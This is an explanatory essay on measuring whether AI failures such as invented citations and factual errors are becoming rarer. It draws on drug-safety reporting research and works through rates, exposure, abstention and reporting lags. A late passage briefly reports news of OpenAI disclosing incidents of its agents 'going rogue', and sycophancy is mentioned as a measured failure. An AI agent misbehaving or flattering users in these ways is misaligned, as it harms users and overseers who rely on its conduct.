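# Verifying claims that a deployed AI failure mode is becoming rarer

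## What the claim says and how to state it so that it can be tested

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes cite articles that don't exist. In a 2023 test, 55% of ChatGPT's citations were fake. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) repeated the test and found that recent models rarely invent citations. But *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that invented citations in published papers were still becoming more common in August 2025, the last month it measured.

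Both findings can be right, because "AI makes up fewer citations than it used to" has several readings, and the evidence supports some of them and contradicts others. Developers, users and commentators make similar claims about many faults of deployed AI systems (those that people already use for real work), usually just as vaguely. Nobody can check such a claim until someone specifies exactly what has fallen.

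A failure mode is one defined kind of fault in an AI system's output or action, such as citing a work that does not exist. Exposure is the amount of use in which that failure could have happened, measured in responses, claims, tasks, users or, for a driverless car, miles. The failure count is the number of failures in a period, and the failure rate is that count divided by exposure.

"Rarer" normally refers to the rate, but the damage often depends on the count, and the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a chatbot supplies 10 million references in one year and invents 5% of them, or 500,000. The next year it supplies 80 million and invents 1%, or 800,000. The rate has fallen by 80%, but the count has risen by 60%. A repository with a higher rate can also have a lower count. Zhao and colleagues estimate that in August 2025, invented references made up 1.91% of all references on SSRN,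 a repository of social-science working papers, and 0.27% in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. Yet SSRN gained about 767 invented references that month and PubMed Central about 8,140, because PubMed Central takes in far more references.

Drug regulators have dealt with this kind of problem for much longer than AI companies have. They monitor medicines after they go on sale, a practice called pharmacovigilance. WHO's *Regulation and Prequalification* page describes it as detecting, assessing, understanding and preventing adverse effects. It is needed because clinical trials give a medicine to a fairly small number of selected people for a short time, so some side effects appear only later. Tests of an AI model before release have a similar weakness, since the developer picks the prompts and the public then asks for things the developer did not think of. Much of the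 later evidence about medicines comes from spontaneous reports, which people submit without being asked. In the United States, the national drug regulator, the FDA, collects them in a database now called the Adverse Event Monitoring System. FDA's *Drug Adverse Event Overview* says these reports "cannot be used to estimate the incidence of these events." The same warning applies to complaints about a chatbot on social media, support tickets and clicks on the thumbs-down button, because these are also spontaneous reports.

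### Why fewer reports need not mean fewer failures

The reason fits in one line:

> reports = exposure × failure rate × probability that someone notices the failure × probability that someone who noticed it reports it

The last factor is the reporting probability. The equation makes no assumption about how people behave, because each factor is a share of the cases left by the earlier ones. It covers only reports of genuine failures, and false reports are additional. A user can complain about a citation that turns out to be real, just as a patient can blame a medicine for an unrelated rash, and the FDA does not require proof of the connection before someone reports it.

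A fall in user reports reveals little about whether a failure has become rarer. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot gives a million responses with citations in a quarter, and 2% of them, or 20,000, cite a work that does not exist. Users notice one in ten of these failures, or 2,000, and report one in fifty of those they notice, so the developer receives 40 reports. The next quarter it receives 20. Any one of four changes could account for the whole drop: the model improved and now fails in 1% of responses, half the users left for a competitor, users came to trust the chatbot and check citations half as often, or users became so used to invented citations that they report half as many of those they notice.

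Complaint counts can mislead even more when several of these factors change at once. If exposure and the failure rate both double, there are now 80,000 failures. If readers also notice half as large a share of them as before, and are a quarter as likely to report the ones they notice, the developer again receives 20 reports, so complaints have halved even though failures have quadrupled.

Each of these shifts is plausible. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) found no overt user reaction to 79% of the failures in a large set of chatbot conversations. Some of those users may have noticed the failure and said nothing, so the figure does not separate noticing from reporting. Failures can also become harder to notice as models improve, since a citation with a real title and one false coauthor looks more convincing than a citation to a journal that does not exist.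 The FDA lists media attention, lawsuits, the nature of the event, time on the market and the reporting rules among the factors that affect reporting. Time on the market alone can produce a decline in reports. In the Weber effect, reports about some medicines peak within about two years of launch and then fall.

To get from a change in reports to a change in the failure rate, one has to divide out the other three factors:

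> change in failure rate = change in reports ÷ (change in exposure × change in noticing × change in reporting)

Here each "change" is the later value divided by the earlier one. A company knows its own exposure, at least roughly, and can divide by it. Changes in noticing and reporting are harder to account for. *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents* examines 20,854 German reports from 2000 to 2019, along with estimates of how many people took the medicines. It lists the reaction, the age of the drug, the kind of reporter, media attention and changes in the law as influences on the number of reports, and concludes that nobody can separate their individual contributions. Someone who has only a feeling that complaints have become less frequent has much less evidence than that study had.

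Testing the claim requires measuring the failure rate more directly, so the claim has to state which failures it counts, out of what total, for which users and over what period.

### The event

A claim about "invented citations" needs to define the term, because a reference has a title, authors, a journal, a year and usually an identifier, and a model can get any of them wrong. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, took 69 passages from biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked models to supply it. They classed a reply as fabricated only when its title matched no paper in four bibliographic indexes, so a real title with a made-up list of coauthors did not count. Zhao and colleagues likewise looked only for titles that do not exist. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing-education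 papers, uses a wider definition. One of its examples of a hallucinated reference has a real title and the right venue but gets every author wrong, and the other two studies would not count it.

How strictly a correct reference is defined can decide the answer. In the test by Topaz and colleagues, two Anthropic models did about equally well on a loose standard, which required a real paper and an identifier that led to it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 met it in 76.6% of responses and Claude Opus 4.6 in 77.6%. On a strict standard, which required the right title, identifier, journal, year and authors, Sonnet succeeded in only 19.9% of responses and Opus in 54.6%. A loose standard can also overstate a decline. If models stop inventing titles but keep inventing coauthors, a count of invented titles will fall to zero while references are still wrong. Across all 26 models, when a reference did lead to a real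 paper, the list of authors was right only about half the time, and the usual error was a correct first author followed by invented coauthors.

The definition has to include the search method, because "does not exist" in practice means "did not turn up in these indexes". A real report missing from those indexes will be counted as invented. If the later measurement uses better indexes than the earlier one, the measured failure rate will fall even if the models haven't changed.

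The claim should also specify severity. Severity can be graded by the error itself, as OpenAI does when it separates major factual errors from minor ones, or by the error's consequences. An invented case in a court filing and an invented paper in a student's private notes are the same kind of error, but their consequences are very different. A claim that covers both should say so, because a percentage drop matters less if it comes entirely from harmless cases.

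Whether a failure is becoming rarer also depends on the stage at which it is counted. Laboratory tests count false references that a model produces. Audits of published papers count those that a model produced, an author kept, and editors or moderators let through. Because this second kind of failure requires human error too, it can become more frequent even as models produce false references less often, if more authors rely on models or fewer of them check. This explains part of the puzzle about invented citations without disputing any of the data.

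### The unit of exposure

Exposure should count only uses in which the failure could have occurred. If 100 people each send a chatbot one request, five of them ask for sources, and one of those five gets an invented source, the failure rate is 1% of responses or 20% of requests for sources. If the service then adds a popular image generator, the first rate will fall as people request pictures, even though the risk to anyone who asks for sources hasn't changed. Drug safety research also uses imperfect denominators. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* compares the number of reports with the number of people who have outpatient prescriptions, which leaves out hospital patients and people who only buy medicines over the counter, and includes people who never took the pills. The number of registered accounts has similar flaws as a measure of exposure to invented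 citations, and is probably a worse measure than prescriptions are of drug use.

Even with the right kind of use in the denominator, one still has to choose whether to count claims, responses or larger units. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document released with the GPT-5 models, shows how much this choice can matter. Its figures date from August 2025 and cover models that have since been superseded, but an outsider can use them to do the calculation. OpenAI ran its old and new models with web browsing on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, then used another language model with web access to find factual errors. The fast model, gpt-5-main, succeeded GPT-4o, while gpt-5-thinking, which works through a problem at length before answering, succeeded o3. The first three rows below use the values OpenAI published, and the last row is calculated from them.

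| | GPT-4o | gpt-5-main | Fall | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect claims, as a share of all claims | 12.9% | 9.6% | 26% | 12.7% | 4.5% | 65% |
| Responses with at least one major incorrect claim | 20.6% | 11.6% | 44% | 22.0% | 4.8% | 78% |
| Correct claims per response | 6.8 | 5.9 | 13% | 7.7 | 7.2 | 6% |
| Incorrect claims per response (derived) | about 1.0 | about 0.63 | 38% | about 1.1 | about 0.34 | 70% |

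So did factual errors fall by 26%, 38% or 44% between GPT-4o and gpt-5-main? All three.

The middle figure, the average number of incorrect claims per response, can be derived from two other numbers. Let *h* be the share of claims that are incorrect and *c* the average number of correct claims per response. Correct claims make up 1 − *h* of the total, so an average response contains *c* / (1 − *h*) claims, of which *c* × *h* / (1 − *h*) are incorrect. For GPT-4o that is 6.8 × 0.129 / 0.871, or about 1.0. For gpt-5-main it is 5.9 × 0.096 / 0.904, or about 0.63. These results are approximate because they assume that OpenAI pooled all the claims before calculating the percentage. If OpenAI instead calculated a percentage for each response and averaged them, the true numbers would be somewhat different.

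The derivation also shows that the extra improvement comes from gpt-5-main making fewer claims. GPT-4o made about 7.8 factual claims per response on average and gpt-5-main about 6.5, or 16% fewer. Each claim was also 26% less likely to be wrong, so the average response contained 38% fewer errors.

The 44% is harder to interpret because the unit changes from the claim to the response, and the event changes from any error to a major one. Major errors may have fallen faster than minor ones, or they may have been scattered over many responses before and now cluster in a few. The published figures are not enough to distinguish these explanations. For a person who asks a question and acts on the answer, the share of responses with a major error is probably the most useful of the three measures. A fact-checker who goes through a document line by line will care more about the rate per claim. Comparing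 the 44% for one model with the 26% for another does not show that the first model improved more.

The choice of unit still matters with newer models. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a set of questions that people find easy, reports results both per attempt and per family. A family is a question together with its close variants, and a model passes it only by answering all of them correctly and consistently. From OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to its GPT-6.2 Astra, wrong answers fell from 3.12% of attempts to 2.24%, a drop of 28%, while failed families fell from 16.6% to 7.6%, a drop of 54%. The choice of unit can also reverse a ranking. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon gave a wrong answer in 4.44% of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol in 3.86%, yet Carbon failed slightly fewer families, 19.5% against 20.9%, presumably because its errors were concentrated in fewer families. Similarly, a failure could become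 rarer per attempt without becoming rarer per question.

### Users, models and dates

A rate measured on one model can differ from the rate that users of a service experience. When GPT-5 came out, ChatGPT chose between a fast model and a reasoning model for each request, and switched to smaller "mini" versions once a user reached the usage limit. The figures for gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking therefore describe only part of what ChatGPT's users received, and heavy users on tight limits would have received more answers from the mini versions. The production figures above also all come from tests with web browsing on, but OpenAI notes that many requests from software developers through the API do not use browsing. The same change of model can also affect groups differently. In OpenAI's early measurements on live traffic, sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, fell by 69%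 for free users and 75% for paying users.

The task matters as much as the user. "Rare in tests of new models" is true of the test that Queen and Zou repeated, in which the model writes a short literature review and can choose which works to cite. Topaz and colleagues set a harder task, in which the model had to fill one particular gap, complete every bibliographic field and work without web search. The five models in their set that first appeared in 2026 fabricated 35.3% of their responses. The two tests used different models, so the task is not the only possible reason for the difference in results. But a student who wants "some sources on migraine" and an author who wants the one paper behind a half-remembered sentence face different risks, and a decline for the student is weak evidence of a decline for the author.

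The claim's meaning also depends on what is being compared. A company that says its new model invents fewer citations than the last one is comparing successive models. A subscriber who says the chatbot has improved since spring is comparing one service over time, including any changes its owner made to search tools, instructions and routing. A journal editor has to deal with every model in use, including old ones, free ones and ones run on laptops. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that 90% of requests go to a good model that invents 1% of its references and 10% go to a cheap one that invents 30%. The overall rate is 3.9%. Both models then improve, to 0.5% and 25%, but the cheap one's share of requests rises to 20%. The overall rate is now 5.4%, so the editor sees a larger share of fake references.

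Real models differ enough for this to happen. In the tests by Topaz and colleagues, fabrication ranged from 10.2% of responses for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a small model from the French company Mistral. Wherever a developer had supplied models of different sizes, the smallest named real papers least often. The average over all 26 models was 55.4%, but as they point out, it describes the models they selected, not worldwide use. Working out the editor's rate would also require knowing how much each model is used.

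Dates deserve more care than they usually get. The rising numbers from Zhao and colleagues end in August 2025, while Queen and Zou report their results as of September 2026, more than a year later. Papers also reach print some time after they are written, so the published record lags behind the models. *Testing Our Foundations* has newer signs of a rise, with 3 verified cases in the 2025 proceedings of SIGCSE TS, a large computing-education conference, and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. But those papers too were written before the newest models came out, and 17 references in seven papers from one conference make a small sample. The count in print may have already started to fall, or growing use may have kept it rising.

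Developers change models without renaming them, so a model's name doesn't establish a date either. OpenAI says its comparison values for models still in service come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from the values it published at launch. Someone who takes the old figure from one document and the new figure from another may therefore be comparing with a version that was already out of use.

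Finally, people should choose the smallest fall that would matter before they look at the results. One way is to calculate how far the failure rate must fall to keep the number of failures level as use grows. If use multiplies by *g*, the rate must fall by 1 − 1/*g*, which is half if use doubles and two thirds if it triples. If use doubles in a year and the rate falls by only 20%, the number of failures rises by 60%. That is no help to a librarian worried about the number of fakes in circulation, though an individual user may welcome the lower rate.

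It is better to know before testing whether the test can detect the smallest fall that matters. If that is a fall of a fifth and the test can reliably detect only a fall of a half, the test cannot settle the claim. Topaz and colleagues report a rate of 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.3% to 14.4%, which is wide because they used only 69 passages. If a successor scored 8% on the same test, the difference could easily be due to chance, although comparing the two models passage by passage would make a real difference somewhat easier to detect.

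### A second number to go with the first

A model can fail less often by answering fewer requests, so any claim about a falling failure rate also needs a measure of how much useful work the system still does.

The clearest example comes from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with one right answer each. A model can answer correctly, answer wrongly, or abstain by declining to give a specific answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports all three rates for two of the company's small reasoning models. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%.

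Errors fell by 65% from o4-mini to gpt-5-thinking-mini, mostly because the newer model was less willing to guess. It was right slightly less often than the older one. Among the questions each model tried to answer, o4-mini was wrong on 75 of 99 (76%) and gpt-5-thinking-mini on 26 of 48 (54%), so an answer from the newer model was still more likely to be wrong than right. Measured this way, the error rate fell by 28%, less than half the headline figure.

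OpenAI argues that this is real progress, because a wrong answer is worse than an admission of ignorance, and that scoring models on accuracy alone rewards guessing. That seems right for most purposes. On accuracy alone, o4-mini would have come out ahead by two points, which is absurd. But the error rate alone is also misleading, because it makes it look as if the newer model answers far more questions correctly than the older one. Reporting both numbers shows that the newer model was only slightly less accurate and made far fewer false statements.

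The same thing happens with citations. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate in the test by Topaz and colleagues, 10.2% of all responses, but it declined to give a reference in 52.1% of them. When it did answer, it fabricated 21.3% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fabricated 13.0% of all responses but declined fewer than 3%, so its rate among answered requests was at most about 13.4%. Opus 4.8 is safer for a user who goes to a library database after a refusal, but it may not be for one who asks again until a reference appears or turns to a worse chatbot.

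Abstention can also be partial and easy to miss. A model that used to list ten sources and now lists four will produce fewer fakes per response even if each source is as doubtful as before. The drop from 6.8 to 5.9 correct claims per response in the GPT-5 figures is a mild case. For citations, the natural figure to report alongside the fakes is the number of real, correctly identified references per request. If that number doesn't fall while the number of fakes does, the system has clearly improved.

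### A template

With these choices made, the claim fits into one sentence:

> Between [first period] and [second period], in [one service, successive models, or everything in use] as used by [population], the share of [unit of exposure] with [event of a stated severity, detected by a stated method] fell by at least [smallest fall that matters], while [second measure] worsened by no more than [margin].

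For invented citations, a claim about one service might use a fall of a half and a margin of a tenth. Someone else could defend other values if they set them in advance.

> When users of one named chatbot service asked for sources, some of the scholarly references it gave had titles that match no work in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex or Google Scholar. The share of such references fell by at least half between October 2025 and October 2026, counting major and minor uses alike. Over the same period, the number of real references per request fell by no more than a tenth. These figures cover free and paying users together, whichever model answered.

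## What user impressions and complaint counts can show

Most people who say that a chatbot invents fewer citations than it used to are relying on having caught fewer themselves or seen fewer complaints from others, without measuring the rate. Both kinds of evidence depend on what people notice, and complaints also depend on what they bother to report.

Even a user who notices every failure sees too few cases to learn much. Suppose a chatbot invents 2% of its references, and a researcher asks it for 50 a month and checks them all. The chance of a month with no fakes is 36%. If the rate halves to 1%, that chance rises to 61%, so a clean month is weak evidence that the rate has changed. The researcher would have to check about 150 references in a row without finding a fake before the old rate of 2% became hard to believe, and few users check that many.

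### Failures that draw no reaction

Pooling data from many users solves the problem of small numbers, but users still have to notice the failures. Potts and Sudhof found no overt user reaction to 79% of chatbot failures in conversations from WildChat, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat's users got free access in return for letting researchers publish their conversations. Potts and Sudhof took the English conversations, removed immediate refusals and adversarial or explicit material, and drew a random sample of 100,000.

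AI models labelled the conversations in two steps. First, three models tagged events in each conversation, such as a factual error by the chatbot or an expression of frustration by the user. Claude Opus 4.6 then read a short report of those tags, but not the conversation itself, and decided whether the conversation contained a failure. It labelled a failure visible if the user reacted, for instance by correcting the chatbot or repeating the request, and invisible otherwise. Conversations with both kinds of failure counted as mixed.

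Opus found failures in 62,557 conversations, of which 79% were invisible, 12% visible and 9% mixed. "Failure" is broad here and includes competent answers that missed what the user wanted. A second model, GPT-5.4, disagreed with Opus on 6% of labels in a sample of 10,000, but both models read the same report of tags, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the labels are correct. They agreed less on the tag for factual errors, with a kappa of 0.49 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

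Some of the users who didn't react had probably noticed the failure. In 63% of the sampled conversations the user sent only one message, and a user who reads a bad answer and closes the window leaves no record of having noticed the problem. Among conversations with more than one user message, the invisible share was 50%. The most common pattern was what Potts and Sudhof call the walkaway, in which the user leaves without getting what they came for. Users therefore probably overlooked well under 79% of the failures. Complaint counts miss both the failures users overlooked and those they noticed but didn't report.

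How often users react to a failure depends on what they are doing. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can run the code and see it fail. Confident wrong answers that users accepted were associated with factual subjects. An invented citation is this second kind of failure, because it looks fine until somebody searches for it. If a chatbot's users move from writing code to writing literature reviews, complaints per failure will probably drop.

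### Why subtler errors draw fewer complaints

Potts and Sudhof tested whether newer models fail less by having four of them answer the messages from 2,000 of the single-message conversations. They call the result Future-2K. The original answers, from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, had a failure rate of 41.7%, while the newer models' failure rates were under 10%.

This is decent evidence of a real fall, at least on requests that people made in 2023 and 2024. It may overstate the fall somewhat, because Opus 4.6 was judging its own answers and those of similarly capable models, and could have missed errors that it would have caught in GPT-4's answers. Potts and Sudhof add that most of the remaining failures were still invisible. That finding carries little weight, because no user saw the new answers and could have reacted to them.

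The kinds of fault that disappeared are more informative. The table compares the original answers with Claude Sonnet 4.6's for some of the tags that changed most.

| Tag | Original answers (of 2,000) | Sonnet 4.6 (of 2,000) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifted off topic | 74 | 0 | −100% |
| Conversation stalled | 167 | 8 | −95% |
| Answered without clarifying the request | 790 | 434 | −45% |
| Made an assumption without saying so | 316 | 199 | −37% |
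| Delivered more than the user asked for | 344 | 558 | +62% |

Faults that a user can see at a glance almost disappeared, while unstated assumptions, which a user has to think about to spot, fell by little more than a third. The models that tagged the faults agreed poorly on the less obvious ones, with a kappa of about 0.2 for unstated assumptions, so the exact percentages don't mean much. The direction still makes sense, because developers hear about the obvious faults and fix them first.

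Complaints can fall without any drop in fabricated references if the fabrications become harder to notice. Suppose users notice 60% of blatant fabrications, such as a journal that does not exist, and 5% of subtle ones, such as a real paper with false coauthors. If one version of a chatbot produces 800 blatant fabrications and 200 subtle ones, users notice 480 + 10 = 490. If the next version produces 200 blatant ones and 800 subtle ones, users notice 120 + 40 = 160. Both versions fabricated 1,000 references, but complaints fall by about two thirds if users report what they notice as often as before.

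Complaint counts exaggerate real improvements in the same way. If the blatant fabrications disappear and the 200 subtle ones remain, failures fall by 80% but complaints fall by 98%. The remaining fabrications are also the most likely to get past an author and an editor.

### Noticed failures that nobody reports

Medicine has good figures on how much goes unreported. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had searched intensively for adverse reactions and then checked how many had reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94% of reactions had gone unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. These figures probably include reactions that doctors never recognised as well as ones they recognised but didn't report, since an intensive search can find both.

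Doctors don't reliably report even serious adverse drug reactions. Five studies in general practice found median under-reporting of 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, the median for serious reactions was 95%. Chatbot users have even less reason to report failures, because they have no professional duty to do so and most failures waste only a few minutes of their time.

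Report counts can still reflect the trend in failures if the rate of under-reporting stays constant. If 6% of failures are always reported, halving the failures halves the reports. But when most failures go unreported, a small change in under-reporting can greatly change the number of reports. If under-reporting rises from 94% to 97%, reports halve even if failures are just as common. At the ends of Hazell and Shakir's range, 82% and 98%, the reported share is 18% and 2%, a ninefold difference. That range compares different studies, not one system over time, but it shows that reporting can vary far more than most improvements anyone would want to detect.

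### Does reporting fade as a product ages?

The Weber effect is a fall in reports after a peak about two years from launch, and it would make almost any ageing product look safer. J. C. P. Weber described it in 1984 from British reports about a class of anti-inflammatory painkillers. Under a British scheme at the time, prescribers were told to watch new medicines closely for their first two years, which may explain the timing of the peak.

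Weber attributed the decline to fewer reports of mild reactions. Doctors kept reporting serious ones, such as perforated ulcers, at a fairly constant rate. *The Weber Effect* (Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues, 2014) quotes this detail from the original paper, but people who cite the effect often leave it out. The same distinction is useful for checking complaints about AI. If only complaints about trivial faults have fallen, people may have stopped bothering to report them. A similar fall in complaints about serious faults is harder to explain that way.

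To test whether the Weber effect still occurs, Hoffman and colleagues counted 334,984 American reports on 62 drugs that the FDA approved between 2006 and 2010. Reports typically rose for about three quarters and then stayed roughly flat for the next three years. Of the 42 drugs with enough data to test for a decline after the second year, only six showed a significant one. Four of the five authors worked for a company that analyses such reports, so they had some interest in the data being sound. They also had no figures on how many patients took the drugs. If that number was growing, a flat count of reports would mean that reports per patient were falling.

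*Reporting rates of adverse reactions to specialty care medicines* (Modgill, Dormegny and Lewis, 2020) used sales as a stand-in for exposure. It found no evidence of a Weber effect, as reporting rose with the number of patients exposed.

Reports can follow the Weber pattern, rising and then falling, for reasons unrelated to reporting habits. *Diverging Safety Signals* (Belančić, Mas and colleagues, 2025) tracked European reports on three treatments for spinal muscular atrophy, a rare muscle-wasting disease, from 2017 to 2024. Reports on nusinersen, the oldest, doubled each year until about 2019 and then fell by 16% a year. Reports on risdiplam tripled each year throughout, and those on the gene therapy onasemnogene abeparvovec rose sharply and then levelled off. Only nusinersen fitted the Weber pattern, but the other two came on the market three and four years later, so they had less time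 to show a decline, and nusinersen's patients may have been switching to them. The study had no data on how many patients took each drug.

The abstract of one paper on nusinersen presents the fall in reports as a sign of "a stabilizing safety profile for nusinersen", but its conclusion suggests that the decline may reflect competition and lower use. Someone who read only the abstract could easily conclude that nusinersen had become safer.

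Sometimes the decline is real. The manufacturer of iguratimod, a Japanese arthritis drug, had to follow every patient, so the figures did not depend on who chose to report. Adverse reactions were most frequent just after launch and then became rarer, and *Effectiveness of drug safety measures* attributes much of the fall to the company's warnings to doctors. Spontaneous reports alone could not have shown whether reactions had become rarer or doctors had lost interest in reporting them.

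Reporting fades over time for some products but not for others, so developers have no standard correction for this fading, known as the Weber effect, to apply to complaints about a two-year-old chatbot. To find out whether reporting has faded for a particular chatbot, a developer needs usage data and, ideally, a count of failures that doesn't rely on voluntary reports.

### Reports that somebody prompted

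Companies can increase reporting just by asking for reports. For most new medicines in Japan, company representatives regularly visit hospitals and clinics during the first six months to collect reports of side effects, a practice called "early post-marketing phase vigilance". In *Bias in Spontaneous Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Japan*, Matsuda, Aoki and colleagues (2015) studied how reporting changed when the visits stopped. They work for the drug company Chugai and used its records of 5,967 reactions to five drugs, covering the first two years of sales.

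For three of the five drugs, reports peaked within the first six months, much earlier than in Weber's pattern, even though shipments generally kept growing. For all five, doctors reported a larger share of reactions within two weeks while the visits were going on than in the six months afterward. The ratio of serious to non-serious reports also rose for all five after the visits ended, which would happen if doctors had stopped reporting minor problems.

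The study could not prove that the visits were responsible. Nearly every new drug in Japan gets them, so Matsuda and colleagues had no comparison group. Doctors may also pay more attention to any new drug in its first months. Other factors affected the number of reports too. Reports on one drug, eldecalcitol, rose again after about a year because regulators had lifted a two-week limit on prescriptions and many more people were taking it.

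A chatbot developer that asks for feedback after every answer during a launch, and then removes the pop-up, should expect reports to drop. Weaker prompts have less effect on reporting. When the European Union put 11 medicines on a list for additional monitoring, reports of adverse reactions showed no immediate jump for any of them, only a gradual rise over the following year (Segec, Slattery and colleagues, 2020, *Does additional monitoring status increase the reporting of adverse drug reactions?*).

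Complaint counts can also change when reporting rules change or when another problem draws people's attention. *Prescribing trends and spontaneous reporting patterns of adverse drug reactions* attributes a rise in German reports on ADHD medicines in 2017 and 2018 to a new law on which reports companies had to forward. Reports then fell between 2021 and 2022, possibly because people were busy reporting reactions to COVID-19 vaccines instead.

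### Publicity

News coverage can have a much larger effect than any of these. In 2017 New Zealand moved 45,000 patients to a new generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. The following year, newspapers and then television ran stories about patients who felt worse on it. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, counted the reports about the drug that reached the national monitoring centre. The centre received six a month before the coverage, 79 a month during the four months of television coverage, and about as many afterwards as before the coverage. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the broadcasts mentioned, rose from 0.4 a month to 24.

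This is the notoriety effect, though MacKrill and colleagues think the coverage may also have brought on some of the symptoms in the extra reports. People who expect a side effect can start to feel it, which is called the nocebo effect. Press coverage of invented citations won't make a chatbot invent more of them, but readers who have seen the story will check more references, and some will blame the chatbot for a real paper that they failed to find.

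The aftermath matters most for claims of decline. Reports about the New Zealand generic collapsed between October 2018 and the following March, although the pill had not changed. A comparison that starts during a scandal will nearly always show an improvement. The same risk arises with AI, since people tend to start counting a failure when it is in the news.

Publicity also changes what people report. In American reports on semaglutide, the drug in Ozempic and Wegovy, mentions of panic attacks rose from 6.7 per 10,000 reports in 2018–2022 to 42.0 in 2023–2024, after European regulators had opened a review of the drug's psychiatric safety (Melamed, Parsi‐Zahabi and colleagues, 2026, *Semaglutide and Panic Attacks*). Randomised trials showed no consistent increase in panic attacks or anxiety, so Melamed and colleagues think publicity is the likelier explanation. Attention can also spread to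 similar products, which is called the ripple effect (Hamazaki and Uesawa, 2024, *Characterization of Antineoplastic Agents Inducing Taste and Smell Disorders*). A court case about one chatbot's fake citations could therefore increase complaints about its competitors.

Most official warnings don't seem to have effects this large. In *Stimulated Reporting*, Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues (2014) studied 100 drugs about which the FDA had issued an alert. For 43 of them, they could also test a sham alert, set five quarters before the real one. Reports rose by at least half for seven drugs after the real alert and for seven after the sham one, comparing the two quarters before each date with the two after. The median change was 1% for real alerts and 9% for sham ones.

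The sham dates always came earlier in a drug's life, when its use was probably growing faster, and this could have hidden a modest effect of the real alerts. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that every announcement distorts the counts. Four items on the country's most-watched news programme had a far larger effect than a typical regulatory notice.

### Complaints that fall while failures triple

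The following numbers are invented, but none of the changes is extreme compared with those in the drug studies. In this example, a chatbot becomes more popular, its errors get a little harder to spot, and its users get tired of reporting them.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Failure rate | 1% | 1% |
| Failures | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Share noticed | 50% | 40% |
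| Failures noticed | 5,000 | 12,000 |
| Share of those reported | 2% | 0.5% |
| Reports | 100 | 60 |
| Reports per million uses | 100 | 20 |

The model has not improved at all, and three times as many people have met a failure. Yet reports are down by 40%.

Dividing the number of reports by use is right, but here it makes the mistake worse. Reports per million uses have fallen by 80%, twice the drop in the raw count, because growth in use had offset part of the fall in reporting. The division removes the distortion caused by that growth but leaves the others, which had been partly cancelling it out.

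We can use the four-factor equation to test how fragile such a claim is. Let *r* be the new number of reports per use divided by the old number, here 0.2, and let *k* be the new share of failures that people both notice and report divided by the old share. The new failure rate is then *r* / *k* times the old one. For the failure rate to have at least halved, *r* / *k* must be at most 0.5, so *k* must be at least 0.4. The claim therefore fails if people now notice and report less than 40% as large a share of failures as before. In the example, *k* is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, so *r* / *k* is 1 and the failure rate has not changed.

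This test doesn't require an exact value of *k*. If the claim holds for every value of *k* that a sceptic finds plausible, the complaints are some evidence for it. When complaints are voluntary, that will rarely happen unless the drop is very large.

### Reports that have not arrived yet

Some failures are reported late, which makes the most recent months look better than they were. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that by 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Most of the cases dated from May or June, so a chart of them by date would peak in early summer and then fall. But two of the incidents, which OpenAI rated "critical", came to light only months after they happened, so an incident from September might not have surfaced by mid-October.

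OpenAI was changing how it handled such cases at the same time. Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026) describes the six cases that OpenAI released in September as the first under a new disclosure framework, and *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) mentions a new process for reporting safety issues inside the company. A chart by date of publication would therefore show a surge in September and October that would reflect the new rules as much as the agents' behaviour. Neither chart can show whether misbehaviour became more or less common over the summer.

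Epidemiologists face the same problem when they count recent cases of a disease, and they have a standard correction:

> estimated final total = reports so far ÷ share of reports that have usually arrived by that age

The shares come from months old enough for all their reports to have arrived. If a typical month eventually has 200 reports, and 40 of them had arrived by the end of that month, the share at that age is 20%. The example below is for a hypothetical developer that looks at its reports on 31 October.

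| Month of failure | Reports so far | Share usually in by now | Estimated final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| July | 95 | 95% | 100 |
| August | 80 | 80% | 100 |
| September | 50 | 50% | 100 |
| October | 20 | 20% | 100 |

The raw counts fall by 80% from June to October, but the corrected counts don't fall. The October estimate is uncertain because it multiplies a count of only 20 by five. Chance alone gives that count a 95% interval of about 12 to 31, so the final total could be anywhere from 60 to 155. A sensible analyst would leave October out of any claim about a trend.

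The correction assumes that people report as promptly as they used to. In the Japanese drug study, doctors reported more promptly while the company representatives were visiting, so shares calculated from that period would be too high for later months. Dividing by them would make the estimates too low, and reactions would seem to have declined. If reporting speeds up instead, the estimates will be too high and can hide a real decline. The correction also can't account for failures that nobody ever reports.

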